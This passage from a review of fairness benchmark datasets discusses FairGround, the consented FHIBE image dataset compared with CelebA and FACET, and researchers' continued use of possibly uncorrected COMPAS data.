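Researchers who want more variety can use FairGround, the collection of 44 datasets behind Simson and colleagues' comparison. It includes a procedure for choosing small sets of tasks on which fairness methods behave as differently as possible. The first five tasks it picks come from two census datasets, heart disease records, mortgage applications and New York police stops. Three of the seven fairness methods never ranked first by either fairness measure on the usual datasets (Adult, COMPAS and German Credit). Each ranked first somewhere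 in the full collection, so a researcher who used only the usual datasets would have dismissed methods that do well elsewhere.

FairGround also provides some evidence about why predictions collapse. An important factor in every method's effect on the equalized odds gap was how well the other features predict the sensitive attribute. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a gap is easier to close without making the scores more uniform when the features reveal group membership, although that calculation was for demographic parity.

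About 60% of FairGround's datasets come from the United States, and none contains images. FairGround still includes three versions of COMPAS. One has 6,172 people, the same number as the version that contains the wrongly counted recidivists. Cooper and colleagues offer another large alternative, a cleaned set of US mortgage applications with 244,107 records for New York in 2017 alone.

### New image datasets

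*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) introduces the most careful new image dataset, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which was collected at Sony AI. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. They consented, were paid, reported their own pronouns and ancestry, and can withdraw their pictures at any time. The paper compares FHIBE with 27 earlier datasets. Most of those used images scraped from the internet, only four mentioned consent, and seven had been withdrawn by their creators.

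FHIBE addresses the ethical problems of older image datasets, but it is less suited to replacing CelebA as a benchmark. A fairness penalty has to act during training, and FHIBE is meant for evaluating existing models on tasks such as face detection and pose estimation. CelebA's training set also has almost 16 times as many images as FHIBE. FHIBE's small groups are another problem. Dividing it by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each, compared with 180 images of blond men in CelebA's test set.

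Other recent datasets have different gaps. Casual Conversations, a collection of consented videos, mostly shows people indoors and facing the camera. FACET has 31,702 images with labels for perceived attributes, but it doesn't identify which images show the same person, and its subjects didn't consent. For now, a researcher training a deep network under a fairness penalty could use CelebA to test whether the network collapses and FHIBE to check whether the finished model works for real groups of people.

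### How much do researchers still use COMPAS and CelebA?

Both datasets are still in regular use. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counted 30 studies that used COMPAS and 48 that used Adult. There seems to be no comparable recent count for CelebA, but researchers often test new methods on both COMPAS and CelebA. Examples include *FedFACT* (2025), *APFEx* (2025), the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty of Liu and colleagues, *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) and *FairSplit* (October 2026).

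Some recent papers still describe COMPAS as a standard benchmark despite the criticism of it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls it and Adult "canonical fairness benchmarks", and *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) describes it as well established. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) states that its benchmark datasets, including COMPAS, need no further cleaning. This is wrong for COMPAS, as *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* had shown six years earlier. Other papers probably use uncorrected data too, since *FedFACT* and Liu and colleagues both report 6,172 defendants and *APFEx* reports 6,167, which are the sizes of the uncorrected versions.

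The clearest change is that researchers have added newer data. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* found that the old habits had largely continued in papers from 2023, but that researchers had quickly adopted the census tasks. Liu and colleagues use two of those tasks alongside Adult, COMPAS and CelebA. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) replaces Adult with the census data but keeps COMPAS among its eight evaluations.
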